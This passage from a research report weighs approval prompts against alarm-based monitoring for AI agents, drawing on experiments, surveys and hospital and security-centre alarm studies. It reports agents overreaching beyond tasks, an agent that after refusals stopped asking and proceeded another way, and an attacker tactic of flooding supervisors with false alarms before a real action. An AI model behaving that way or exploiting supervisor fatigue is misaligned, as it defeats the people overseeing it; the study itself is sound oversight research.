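Whether people read prompts carefully also depends on who bears the loss. Herley points out that banks refund most of what their customers lose to online fraud, which gives customers less reason to be careful. Similarly, an employee whose agent deletes a database may bear only a small part of the loss, while the employer and its customers bear the rest. If the employee counts only a tenth of the damage, harmful requests must be ten times as common before reading the prompts seems worthwhile. It can then be rational for the employee to skip prompts even when the firm would be better off if they were read.

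A supervisor might sensibly decide to skip reading prompts for test runs but read every prompt for a deletion. Habituation makes this policy hard to follow if the two kinds of prompt look alike, because the supervisor has to notice that a prompt is for a deletion before deciding to read it.

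## How many harmful agent actions people stop at approval prompts

Two experiments from August 2026 tested how people respond to approval prompts from an AI agent. In one, people refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. In the other, people who had to approve every action refused 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. These rates differ too much for either to serve as a general estimate of how often people stop harmful actions at approval prompts.

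### A dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

The lower figure comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company recruited 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study, where they answered permission prompts in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

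Only 143 testers refused the command. Given the total number of testers, chance would shift the refusal rate by only about two percentage points either way. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, the AI model that allows or blocks actions in Claude Code's auto mode, and it blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports how often the testers and the reviewer disagreed, and the other figures in this table are calculated by subtraction.

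| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed. They were less likely to stop those commands (5%) than the ones the reviewer caught (15%).

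The testers may have been more careless in the test environment than they would be at work, because they had no projects of their own to lose. People in laboratory studies of browser warnings similarly clicked through far more often than ordinary users did. But knowing that someone was evaluating them could also have made the testers more careful.

Changing only one prompt per person kept dangerous commands rare, as they presumably are in real work. A tester who saw ten dangerous commands would have become suspicious. Every dangerous command triggered a prompt, so in the approval formula *p* was 1 and *a* × *r* was 0.136. But *a* and *r* can't be separated, because a single answer doesn't show whether the tester failed to read the command or read it and misjudged it.

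Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. In ordinary use of Claude Code, people refuse 3% of permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, their 13.6% refusal rate for dangerous ones means they could tell the two apart to some extent.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the result in the post announcing auto mode as the default for most plans. The test used clearly dangerous commands, which probably favors the automated reviewer because Anthropic built it to block irreversible and destructive actions. An earlier version of the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach from employees' sessions. The software developer Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that asking people to click OK every few steps will not keep them safe. He also pointed out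 that the automated reviewer still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

The experiment compares two ways of checking an action before it runs, one by a person and one by a model. No group monitored the agent with a veto, so the experiment cannot show whether the same testers would have caught more harmful actions by watching the agent work.

### The fall from 17% to 5%

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The difference looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the percentages come from different people.

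Only testers with long sessions can see a dangerous command after 50 prompts, and they may differ from the rest. For example, they may get through more prompts because they approve quickly. Suppose half the testers are careful and stop 29% of dangerous commands throughout a session, while the other half are hasty and stop 5%. Together they stop 17% early in the session. If only the hasty testers get past 50 prompts, the rate after that point is 5%, even though nobody's attention has changed. This is an extreme case, but a milder version could explain part of the fall. Anthropic does not report how the command's position was chosen or how many testers saw it late in a session.

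The automated reviewer's catch rate did not change with session length, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise. The testers in long sessions may still have differed in other ways from those in short ones.

Studies that follow the same people over time avoid this problem. In the app store experiment by Vance and colleagues, the students caught fewer risky apps as the weeks went on. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 programmers who reviewed pull requests from coding agents. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which a reviewer can approve, comment on or send back. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last tenth. Approval of human-written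 pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

This is decent evidence that individuals check agents less closely as they gain experience. It does not prove that they were wrong to, because the agents may have improved, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality. Reviewing a pull request is also slower and more deliberate than answering a prompt. Some of the fall in Anthropic's experiment is probably real, but the 12-point difference is a poor estimate of how much one person's attention declines.

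### Approvals and rejections in ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August post. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. As the earlier arithmetic showed, neither figure measures how well people review. If harmful actions are rare, most refusals must have other causes, such as the user wanting the agent to take a different approach.

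Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they scrutinise plans more than individual commands. The rate does suggest that many people read the plans, since it is hard to object to something unread. But plans also give people more to disagree with, because a plan covers the whole task and arrives before any work is done, while a request to run the tests leaves little to argue about. The gap between 39% and 3% therefore reflects disagreement as well as attention.

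Many users also avoid some or all prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Some of these rules allowed any command, and many others allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Overall, 62% had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off. In those sessions *p* is close to zero, however careful the person is. The 97% comes only from the remaining prompts, and the people who still answer them may be more careful than average.

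*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming people's files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some cases are counted under both.

### Seven unwanted actions in a simulated day

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of emails, a trip to the airport and travel plans. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying an airport lounge pass nobody had asked for.

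The participants worked under one of three designs:

- With full approval, 34 people allowed or denied every action.
- With automated screening, an AI model had decided beforehand which actions could run. It let eight through and sent ten to the 44 participants in this group, including all seven cases of overreach.
- With user-written rules, 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

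People with full approval blocked 59.6% of the overreach and about 6% of the required actions. With automated screening they blocked 53.9% of the overreach. With user-written rules they blocked the least, 20.1 percentage points less than with full approval after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). The 14.5-point difference between user-written rules and automated screening was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

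Yan did not assign everyone to a group at random. The group with user-written rules had too few people, so Yan later recruited more for that group alone. The initially randomised sample contained 94 people, of whom 16 wrote rules. In that sample, user-written rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than full approval, with an interval from 9.8 to 40.2. The result therefore does not depend on the late recruits, although 16 people is a small group.

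The rules worked badly mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which sent the decision back to them when the action came up. This was understandable in three of the categories, because each contained both wanted and unwanted actions. For deletions, "never" would have stopped the assistant from throwing away a promotional email, and "allow" would have let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. But 23 of 35 people also chose "ask" for private information, where "never" would not have blocked anything the tasks required. They did not know in advance what the tasks would require, so "ask" may have seemed the careful option.

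When the decisions came back, people approved two thirds of the overreach. The table shows the percentage who refused each action when prompted.

| Overreach action | Full approval | Automated screening | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 12% | 16% | 0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 65% | 50% | 39% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 65% | 64% | 41% |
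| Read recent bank transactions | 65% | 59% | 35% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 79% | 70% | 52% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 68% | 61% | 39% |
| Read private messages | 65% | 57% | 26% |

The last column is an unfair comparison because people who had chosen "never" got no prompt to refuse. But even counting automatic blocks, the group with user-written rules stopped only 97 of 245 cases of overreach (39.6%), so the missing prompts don't explain the gap. Yan could not determine why these people approved so much. Perhaps writing rules made them feel they had already made the important decisions. Participants reported high control in all three designs, so their sense of control did not indicate how much they blocked.

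Automated screening cut the prompts from 18 to 10, and seven of those 10 were for overreach, yet people blocked no more overreach than with full approval. This counts against the idea that fewer prompts automatically produce better decisions. It is weak evidence about fatigue, though, because 18 prompts in a session of about 11 minutes are unlikely to tire anyone.

### Why the two results differ so much

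In a third experiment, reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers judge 12 agent actions each, half of them harmful. Many of the harmful actions looked fine in isolation. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a report, and the request gives no sign that the report contains the raw invoices. Each volunteer used one of four prompt designs. The table includes only the conventional one, which gave a short description of the action.

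| | Anthropic | Yan, full approval | Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,053 | 34 | 20 |
| Prompts per person | Varied, sometimes over 50 | 18 | 12 |
| Harmful or unwanted actions per person | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Harmful or unwanted actions stopped | 13.6% | 59.6% | 45.0% |
| Harmless actions refused | Not reported | 5.9% | 8.3% |

The number of prompts in a session explains little of the difference between Anthropic's result and Yan's, because Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of harmful actions even early on, when they had seen few prompts. They may have picked up the habit of clicking through prompts in earlier work, but the experiment did not measure that.

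The base rate of harmful actions could matter a great deal. In Yan's experiment, 39% of the actions were overreach, so a participant soon learned that the assistant often went too far. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among what may have been dozens of routine ones. Yan's participants were also primed before the day began by questions about whether an assistant should buy an optional pass, publish an update or read private messages without being asked. The same kinds of action then came up. None of the three experiments varied the base rate, so its effect is unknown. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when harmful requests are rare.

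The content of the prompt has a measurable effect. Yan's prompts described consequences in everyday language, while Anthropic's testers had to recognise the danger in a command. Hossain and colleagues compared prompts directly:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
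| Also the exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information, organised around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

The difference between the last two designs could be due to chance, but the rise from 45% to over two thirds is large. People also refused more harmless actions and took at least twice as long per decision. At 33 seconds each, 200 prompts would take a supervisor nearly two hours.

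Expertise does not seem to explain the gap. Anthropic describes its testers as professionals, yet they did far worse than Yan's participants, who had no software background. Knowing about the risks may not help much either. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of those who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after accounting for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show cause and effect, but it doesn't support the idea that informed users read more carefully.

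The experiments also counted different things as failures. One counted allowing a call to confirm a flight, which goes beyond the assistant's task but could be helpful, and 88% of people with full approval allowed it. Excluding that call, the people with full approval blocked 68% of the overreach. People can turn down a $25 lounge pass just by knowing they don't want it, but they have to understand a shell command to recognize that it's dangerous.

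Finally, Yan's participants had no task besides supervising the assistant. They were told to make decisions as it acted, as if overseeing a new employee. Anthropic's testers were taking part in a coding study, and the prompts interrupted their work. Prompts usually interrupt an agent's user too, so Anthropic's experiment is more realistic on this point.

### What practitioners say about repeated approval

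Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115 others for *Let the Agent Do It?*. One interviewee who reads each request before deciding called this "exhausting". Another said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. A third worried about permissions at first, but found the requests so alike that they "stopped caring". Time pressure had a similar effect. One person with three hours to deliver something said, "I'm not going to read anything."

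In the survey, 47.7% of those who answered the permission questions said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because people tend to overrate their own diligence.

About three quarters of practitioners also said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and almost two thirds said the same of unexpected requests. If these reports are accurate, *a* is higher for dangerous actions than for routine ones, and a person could skip most prompts and still catch the dangerous ones. But most testers in Anthropic's test approved clearly dangerous commands, which casts doubt on this. Wu and colleagues also found that 21% of developers often let an agent read passwords or other sensitive files without close review.

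An agent may also respond to a refusal by trying another approach. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests while debugging, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on another way. The practitioner could not tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. Experiments that count a refusal as a success may therefore overstate how much harm it prevents.

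### The argument against per-action approval

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives a simple version of the argument against requiring approval for every action. By the three-hundredth harmless request, a person is tired and used to clicking Approve, so a malicious action gets through, whereas someone who gets only five requests reads each one. The argument needs four premises, and support for them has to come from other sources because the paper's results come from modelling, not from experiments on people.

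1. *Agents ask for approval very often.* This is well supported for agents in manual modes. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examines 15 products that ask for approval while they work and finds that most do so for single commands or calls. Anthropic speaks of dozens or hundreds of decisions a day.

2. *Nearly all of the requested actions are harmless.* This is likely, but none of these studies measured the base rate in ordinary work, and the approval rate is no substitute for it.

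3. *People who get many harmless requests stop reading them.* The interviews, the survey answers and the fall from 17% to 5% all point this way, as do the older studies of habituation. What remains unclear is how much of the failure comes from repetition. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so many of them were either not reading from the start or unable to recognise the danger.

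4. *People who have stopped reading will miss the harmful actions.* This is nearly true by definition for anyone who reads nothing. It is less certain for people who skim and slow down when something looks risky. The late figure of 5% is close to the 3% of prompts that people refuse in ordinary use, which would mean that skimming did almost no good by then, if the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate.

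Together, these premises make a good case against the way coding agents have mostly asked for approval, with frequent prompts that show a bare command to someone busy with other work. They do not show that people cannot review an agent's actions. People with full approval in Yan's experiment stopped 59.6% of the overreach, and volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment stopped between 45% and 76% of the harmful actions, depending on the prompt. Both groups had few prompts to answer and no other job to do. Anthropic wrote in March that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, and in August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

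The argument also does not address what should replace the prompts. If a person caught 13.6% of dangerous commands at approval prompts, removing the prompts without replacing them would lower that to zero. Monitoring with a veto would be an improvement only if the same person, with the same workload, noticed and stopped more than 13.6% of dangerous commands in time.

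## False alarms in hospitals and security operations centres

A person can hardly follow every action of an agent that takes hundreds of them in a session, so monitoring with veto will often depend on software that raises an alarm when an action looks suspicious. Hospitals and security operations centres have worked this way for decades. Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood pressure leaves a set range, and security analysts check alerts about possible attacks on their organisation's network. In both places most alarms need no action, and staff who have dealt with many of these may respond late to the next one, or not at all. Researchers call this alarm fatigue. It can result from habituation or from a reasonable expectation that the next alarm won't matter either.

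### Why alarms about rare events are mostly false

Suppose an agent takes 200,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A detector that flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones raises 90 true alarms and 1,999 false ones. Only 4.3% of its alarms are true.

Bayes' rule gives the general result. Write *b* for the base rate and *f* for the false alarm rate, as before, and *d* for the detector's hit rate, meaning the share of harmful actions that set off an alarm. The share of alarms that are true is then

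*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The numerator is the share of all actions that are both harmful and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are harmless but flagged. When *b* is tiny, (1 − *b*) is close to 1, so false alarms far outnumber true ones unless *f* is also tiny.

| Detector | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 90% of harmful and 1% of harmless actions | 90 | 1,999 | 4.3% |
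| Flags 100% of harmful and 1% of harmless actions | 100 | 1,999 | 4.8% |
| Flags 90% of harmful and 0.1% of harmless actions | 90 | 200 | 31% |
| Flags 90% of harmful and 0.01% of harmless actions | 90 | 20 | 82% |

Catching all the harm instead of nine tenths of it hardly makes a detector's alarms more believable. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this point about software that detects break-ins on computer networks. His example is a small network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of which belong to two attempted intrusions. For two thirds of its alarms to be true, a detector that catches every intrusion can flag at most one in 100,000 harmless records.

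Axelsson concluded from research on power stations, mills and ships that most operators would have lost faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false. He acknowledged that nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection.

A milder possibility is probability matching, in which people act on a signal about as often as it is correct. A supervisor who acted on 4.3% of alarms, with no idea which were true, would stop about 4 of the 100 harmful actions. With a less sensitive detector that flags only 70% of harmful actions but just 0.1% of harmless ones, about 26% of alarms would be true, and the same supervisor would stop about 18 harmful actions. A detector that misses more harmful actions can prevent more harm if people trust its alarms more. Real supervisors can usually tell something about which alarms are true, so they should do better than this with either detector.

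### A month of alarms in intensive care

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every monitor alarm recorded in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

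Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found 88.8% of them false. The share ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, to 97% for one kind of slow rhythm. A single patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal in most of the monitor's channels, accounted for 45% of the judged alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

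Even a true alarm may need no response. The monitors raised 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, and 502 of them were true. Of these, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the remaining 168 lasted at least 30 seconds, and treatment guidelines don't call for drugs in shorter episodes. Those 12 were life-threatening events in six patients, five of whom died.

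For this reason, many researchers ask whether an alarm was actionable, meaning that somebody responded to it or should have. Similarly, an alarm that an AI agent is deleting a folder may be accurate, but the supervisor has nothing to do if the user wanted the folder deleted.

### Deaths and injuries

Drew and colleagues describe the death of a monitored patient at a well-known medical centre, which the press reported in 2010. The monitor gave several low heart rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue contributed to the death.

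It is much harder to say how often this happens. The Joint Commission (2013), which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 80 alarm-related deaths and 13 serious injuries over about three and a half years. A US Food and Drug Administration database listed more than 560 alarm-related deaths over four years. The commission also estimated that 85% to 99% of alarms need no clinical intervention, according to *Joint Commission Releases Sentinel Event Alert on Alarm Hazards* (2013), a notice from ECRI, a nonprofit that studies medical device safety.

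These totals can include deaths with causes other than alarm fatigue. The contributing factors ECRI lists include missing or inadequate alarm systems, wrong settings, alarms that staff could not hear everywhere, and alarms that someone had inappropriately turned off. Staff may turn an alarm off because there are too many, but a missing alarm is a different problem. Hospitals also under-report these events, so the totals could overstate or understate the deaths from alarm fatigue. In its *Sentinel Event Data 2023 Annual Review* (2024), the commission warns that mostly voluntary reports cannot show how frequent events are or whether they are becoming more common.

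### How quickly nurses respond

Better evidence on fatigue comes from *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, for which Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children over 210 hours. Half the children were in intensive care and half on a general ward. Among alarms about a child's condition, 12.9% were actionable in intensive care and 1.0% on the ward.

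The researchers looked at alarms that could signal danger and sounded while no clinician was in the room. They measured how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window or door, and grouped the alarms by how many non-actionable alarms the same child had produced in the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three quarters answered within |
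|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, response times rose across the whole range. On the ward, the median response was no slower after 80 alarms than after 20, but after 80, a quarter of alarms went unanswered for nearly an hour or longer.

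Either alarm fatigue or a reasonable judgment about a particular child would explain these delays. A nurse who has found a loose sensor five times in a row has good reason to expect a sixth. Because the study counted earlier alarms from the same patient, it cannot distinguish nurses who are numb to alarms in general from nurses who distrust that patient's monitor. The sample was also too small to adjust for workload or for how ill each child was. The text message on the nurses' phones gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so they had little information for judging each alarm.

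The same hospital later filmed 38 nurses and 100 children for 551 hours. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that 50 of the 11,745 alarms in these recordings, or about one in 235, were actionable. The nurses still responded to alarms, although by Axelsson's reasoning they should have given up on them altogether. When an alarm was actionable, they responded in under a minute on average, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*. This suggests, according to the same summary, that the nurses were good at predicting which alarms would matter. They responded fastest to alarms for lethal heart rhythms.

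Fifty alarms from one unit is a small sample, and a few dangerous delays can be missed in an average. Still, this is the best evidence here that people can keep picking out the important alarms when hardly any are important. Nurses responded slightly more slowly with each hour of the shift, and those with less than a year's experience responded faster than their colleagues. Both results suggest some kind of fatigue.

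*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that most people in the field accept that alarm fatigue grows with the number of alarms, but that there is no agreed way to measure it and no good evidence on exactly how it grows.

### Drug alerts, which interrupt the order

Drug alerts are the closest thing in a hospital to an approval prompt, because they appear while the doctor is placing an order and the doctor has to deal with them before moving on. Bedside alarms, by contrast, do not block any action.

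Clinicians override most drug safety alerts. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found override rates between 49% and 96%, depending on the study. More recently, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* counted 7,098 drug interaction alerts in one hospital, of which doctors overrode 92%. It reports that override rates had stayed high for 20 years.

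The percentage of alerts that clinicians override doesn't by itself show poor judgment, just as the 97% of prompts that Claude Code users approve doesn't. A doctor may override a drug interaction alert knowing that the patient has taken both drugs together for years without trouble. But clinicians have sometimes overridden alerts that were right, and some of those patients were seriously harmed or died.

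In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied why clinicians override alerts. The 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in the study worked at clinics in and around New York and received 326,203 drug alerts and nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. If overload causes the overrides, clinicians should accept a smaller share of alerts when they receive more of them, or when more of them are uninformative. If desensitisation is the cause, they should respond well to a new alert at first and less well as the months pass.

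The results favoured overload as the explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Clinicians accepted less than 1% of the drug alerts, so that rate had little room to fall.

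Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found no sign of desensitisation. Only the flu vaccination reminder showed an early peak and then a decline, probably because patients seen later in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. The lack of desensitisation seems to conflict with studies of security warnings, in which people paid less attention with each repeat. But six reminders is a small sample, and the clinicians, who typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, may already have been habituated to the format when the new ones appeared. Another study, of alerts that asked doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, did find a decline, from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

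Evidence on whether the number of alerts matters is also mixed. Van der Sijs and colleagues found no relationship across studies between how many alerts clinicians received and what share they overrode. But in a randomised trial of public health messages, each extra message per week cut the odds of remembering what a message said by 41%. The trial measured recall, not action, but its result is one of the few that come from an experiment rather than from records of ordinary work. Overall, the quality of alerts seems to matter at least as much as the quantity.

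When a clinician had overridden a drug alert once, they overrode later instances for the same patient 99.9% of the time, so repeating the alert achieved almost nothing. Ancker and colleagues suggest removing such repeats. An "always allow" button does this for agent approval requests, but with more risk, because the same test command can run entirely different code the next day, while the interaction between two drugs stays much the same.

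### Security alerts and the Target breach

Analysts in security operations centres complain about false alarms as much as nurses do. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) is a qualitative study of how these analysts see the alarms their tools produce. Because it describes perceptions rather than counting alarms, the 99% in its title should not be used in a calculation like the one above. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that tools should produce alarms that analysts can interpret, which they expect to reduce burnout and help analysts react promptly.

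The 2013 theft of customer data from the American retailer Target shows what one missed alert can cost. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report that draws on press coverage and outside experts, gives this sequence of events:

| Date in 2013 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 28 November | Target's antivirus software detects malicious activity on a server |
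| 30 November | Attackers install software for moving stolen card data out of the network, and a second detection system raises urgent alerts |
| 2 December | Data begins to leave the network |
| 2–3 December | Attackers update their software, and more alerts follow |
| 12 December | The US Department of Justice tells Target about the breach |

The attackers took 40 million card numbers and up to 70 million other customer records. The equivalent of a veto window was the roughly two days between the first urgent alert and the first data leaving, which was ample time for a person to act. The detection system could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target had not allowed this.

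There is little evidence that alarm fatigue explains why Target did not act on the alert. The Senate staff say only that Target's team might have taken it for a false alarm if the system raised them often. The alert had an unhelpful name, "malware.binary", but people still noticed the intrusion. Dice's *Target Bosses Ignored IT Alert of Impending Breach* (2014), which retells an investigation by Bloomberg, describes how a team in Bangalore spotted it and warned the lead security team in Minneapolis, which did not react. None of the people Bloomberg interviewed could explain why. A firm that has one employee watch an agent and report problems to another could fail in the same way.

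A small field study from April 2026 tested how well analysts judge the alerts they do examine. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a working security operations centre real alarms from that centre and asked them whether each one indicated a true security problem, and why. The employees were right in 83% of cases but could rarely justify their answers correctly.

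The 83% is the analysts' overall accuracy, which doesn't show how often they recognised the true alarms, and that is what matters. With the detector from the start of this section, an analyst who called every alarm false would be right 96% of the time and miss every attack. The analysts also gave each alarm their full attention because a researcher had asked them to, which analysts don't do throughout a long shift. Their weak justifications are another concern, because an analyst who gets the right answer from a sense of what alarms usually look like may do badly on an attack that looks different.

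### Fewer alarms, or better responses?

Ways to reduce alarms are fairly easy to find. One patient in the San Francisco study produced more than 30,000 alarms in six days, largely because nobody had adjusted the monitor. The patient had a long-standing irregular rhythm and a heart rate of 130 to 135, at or just above the hospital's default limit of 130. Raising the limit to 150 would have prevented most of the heart rate alarms.

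A short delay can also prevent many false alarms. In one of the units, the monitors raised 6,196 alarms for a change in the heart signal that can indicate poor blood supply. The change has to last at least a minute to count as a sign of this, and 91% of the alarms were over sooner. Waiting a minute before sounding would have prevented about 5,650 alarms. Every true alarm would also have come a minute later, which doctors may be able to accept. The same delay would be useless against an agent that can empty an account in a second.

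These are estimates of how many alarms a hospital could remove, and they don't show that nurses would respond better to the rest. Evidence on that is scarcer, and some of it is weaker than it looks. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital that retired irrelevant drug alerts, after which pharmacists overrode 86% of alerts instead of 93%. The rate could have fallen this much without the pharmacists reading alerts any more carefully. Suppose they had received 1,000 alerts and overridden 930. If the hospital then removed 500 that they always overrode, they would override 430 of the remaining 500, which is 86%. The pharmacists did get fewer pointless interruptions, which is worth having, but the lower percentage doesn't show that they caught more dangerous prescriptions.

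*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* measured responses more directly. Observers recorded what intensive care nurses did when an alarm sounded, which is the right thing to measure. A response counted as effective if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted it and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. Silencing the alarm without looking into it did not count. After the nurses received a manual on handling alarms, effective responses rose from 38.9% to 46.9%. Other changes between the two periods may have contributed to the rise, and more than half of the responses were still ineffective.

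Neither result shows that fewer patients came to harm. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of medication alerts, covers three further remedies: ranking alerts by severity, requiring doctors to justify overriding the serious ones, and using machine learning to suppress alerts that a particular doctor tends to ignore. Each has proved feasible at single hospitals, but this does not show that they are useful. The third also assumes that the doctor is right to ignore the suppressed alerts. If it were applied to an agent's approval prompts, the supervisors who read the fewest prompts would have the most removed.

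Asking staff about alert fatigue can also mislead, because they may report little fatigue if they ignore the alerts. A participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said the alerts were so ineffective that nobody relied on them, "so there's no fatigue involved there".

Adding alarms can easily make things worse. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors and found mostly negative effects in 30, positive effects in 14 and mixed effects in four. Some staff ignored the alarms or deliberately disabled them. This tally counts small and large studies equally, so it is a poor guide to the size of the effect. It still suggests that a firm should be wary of assuming that adding an alarm system to its agents improves supervision.

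### Unanswered alarms and unanswered prompts

An agent waits at an unanswered prompt but carries on through an unanswered alarm. If a supervisor is as slow as the nurses on the children's ward, where half of the alarms sounding outside the nurse's presence waited almost ten minutes or more, then an alarm gives no protection against a sent email or an instant payment. (A supervisor at a screen has no corridor to walk down, so they should be quicker, provided they are at the screen.)

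A prompt does delay these actions until someone answers, but people can answer without thinking. Drug alerts also interrupt the order, yet the clinicians Ancker and colleagues studied overrode more than 99% of them.

Relying on alarms also changes *w*, the factor in the monitoring formula that represents the chance that the supervisor is watching when the harmful action happens. If they look only when an alarm sounds, *w* becomes the detector's hit rate, *d*, multiplied by the chance that they respond to the alarm. Alarm fatigue lowers the chance of a response, much as approval fatigue lowers *a*, the chance that a person attends to a prompt. The evidence from hospitals therefore counts against both modes and is not a reason to replace prompts with monitoring.

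People who supervise AI agents may find it harder than nurses do to pick out the alarms that matter. Nurses know their patients, and a sensor that slips off today will probably slip off the same way tomorrow. A supervisor may know little about the files the agent is working on.

Supervisors of some agents also have to deal with attackers, which hospital staff watching heart monitors do not. Axelsson mentions old advice that burglars should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. The thieves who robbed Target sent the stolen data out between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., presumably to hide it in the busiest traffic of the day. Someone who plants instructions for an agent could go further and control the false alarm rate, by having the agent set off a string of harmless alarms before the real attack.

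In the example of 200,000 actions, the detector misses 10 harmful ones, which are scattered among the nearly 198,000 it does not flag. A supervisor can catch them only by watching the agent when there is no alarm.

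## Complacency and lapses of attention in people who monitor machines

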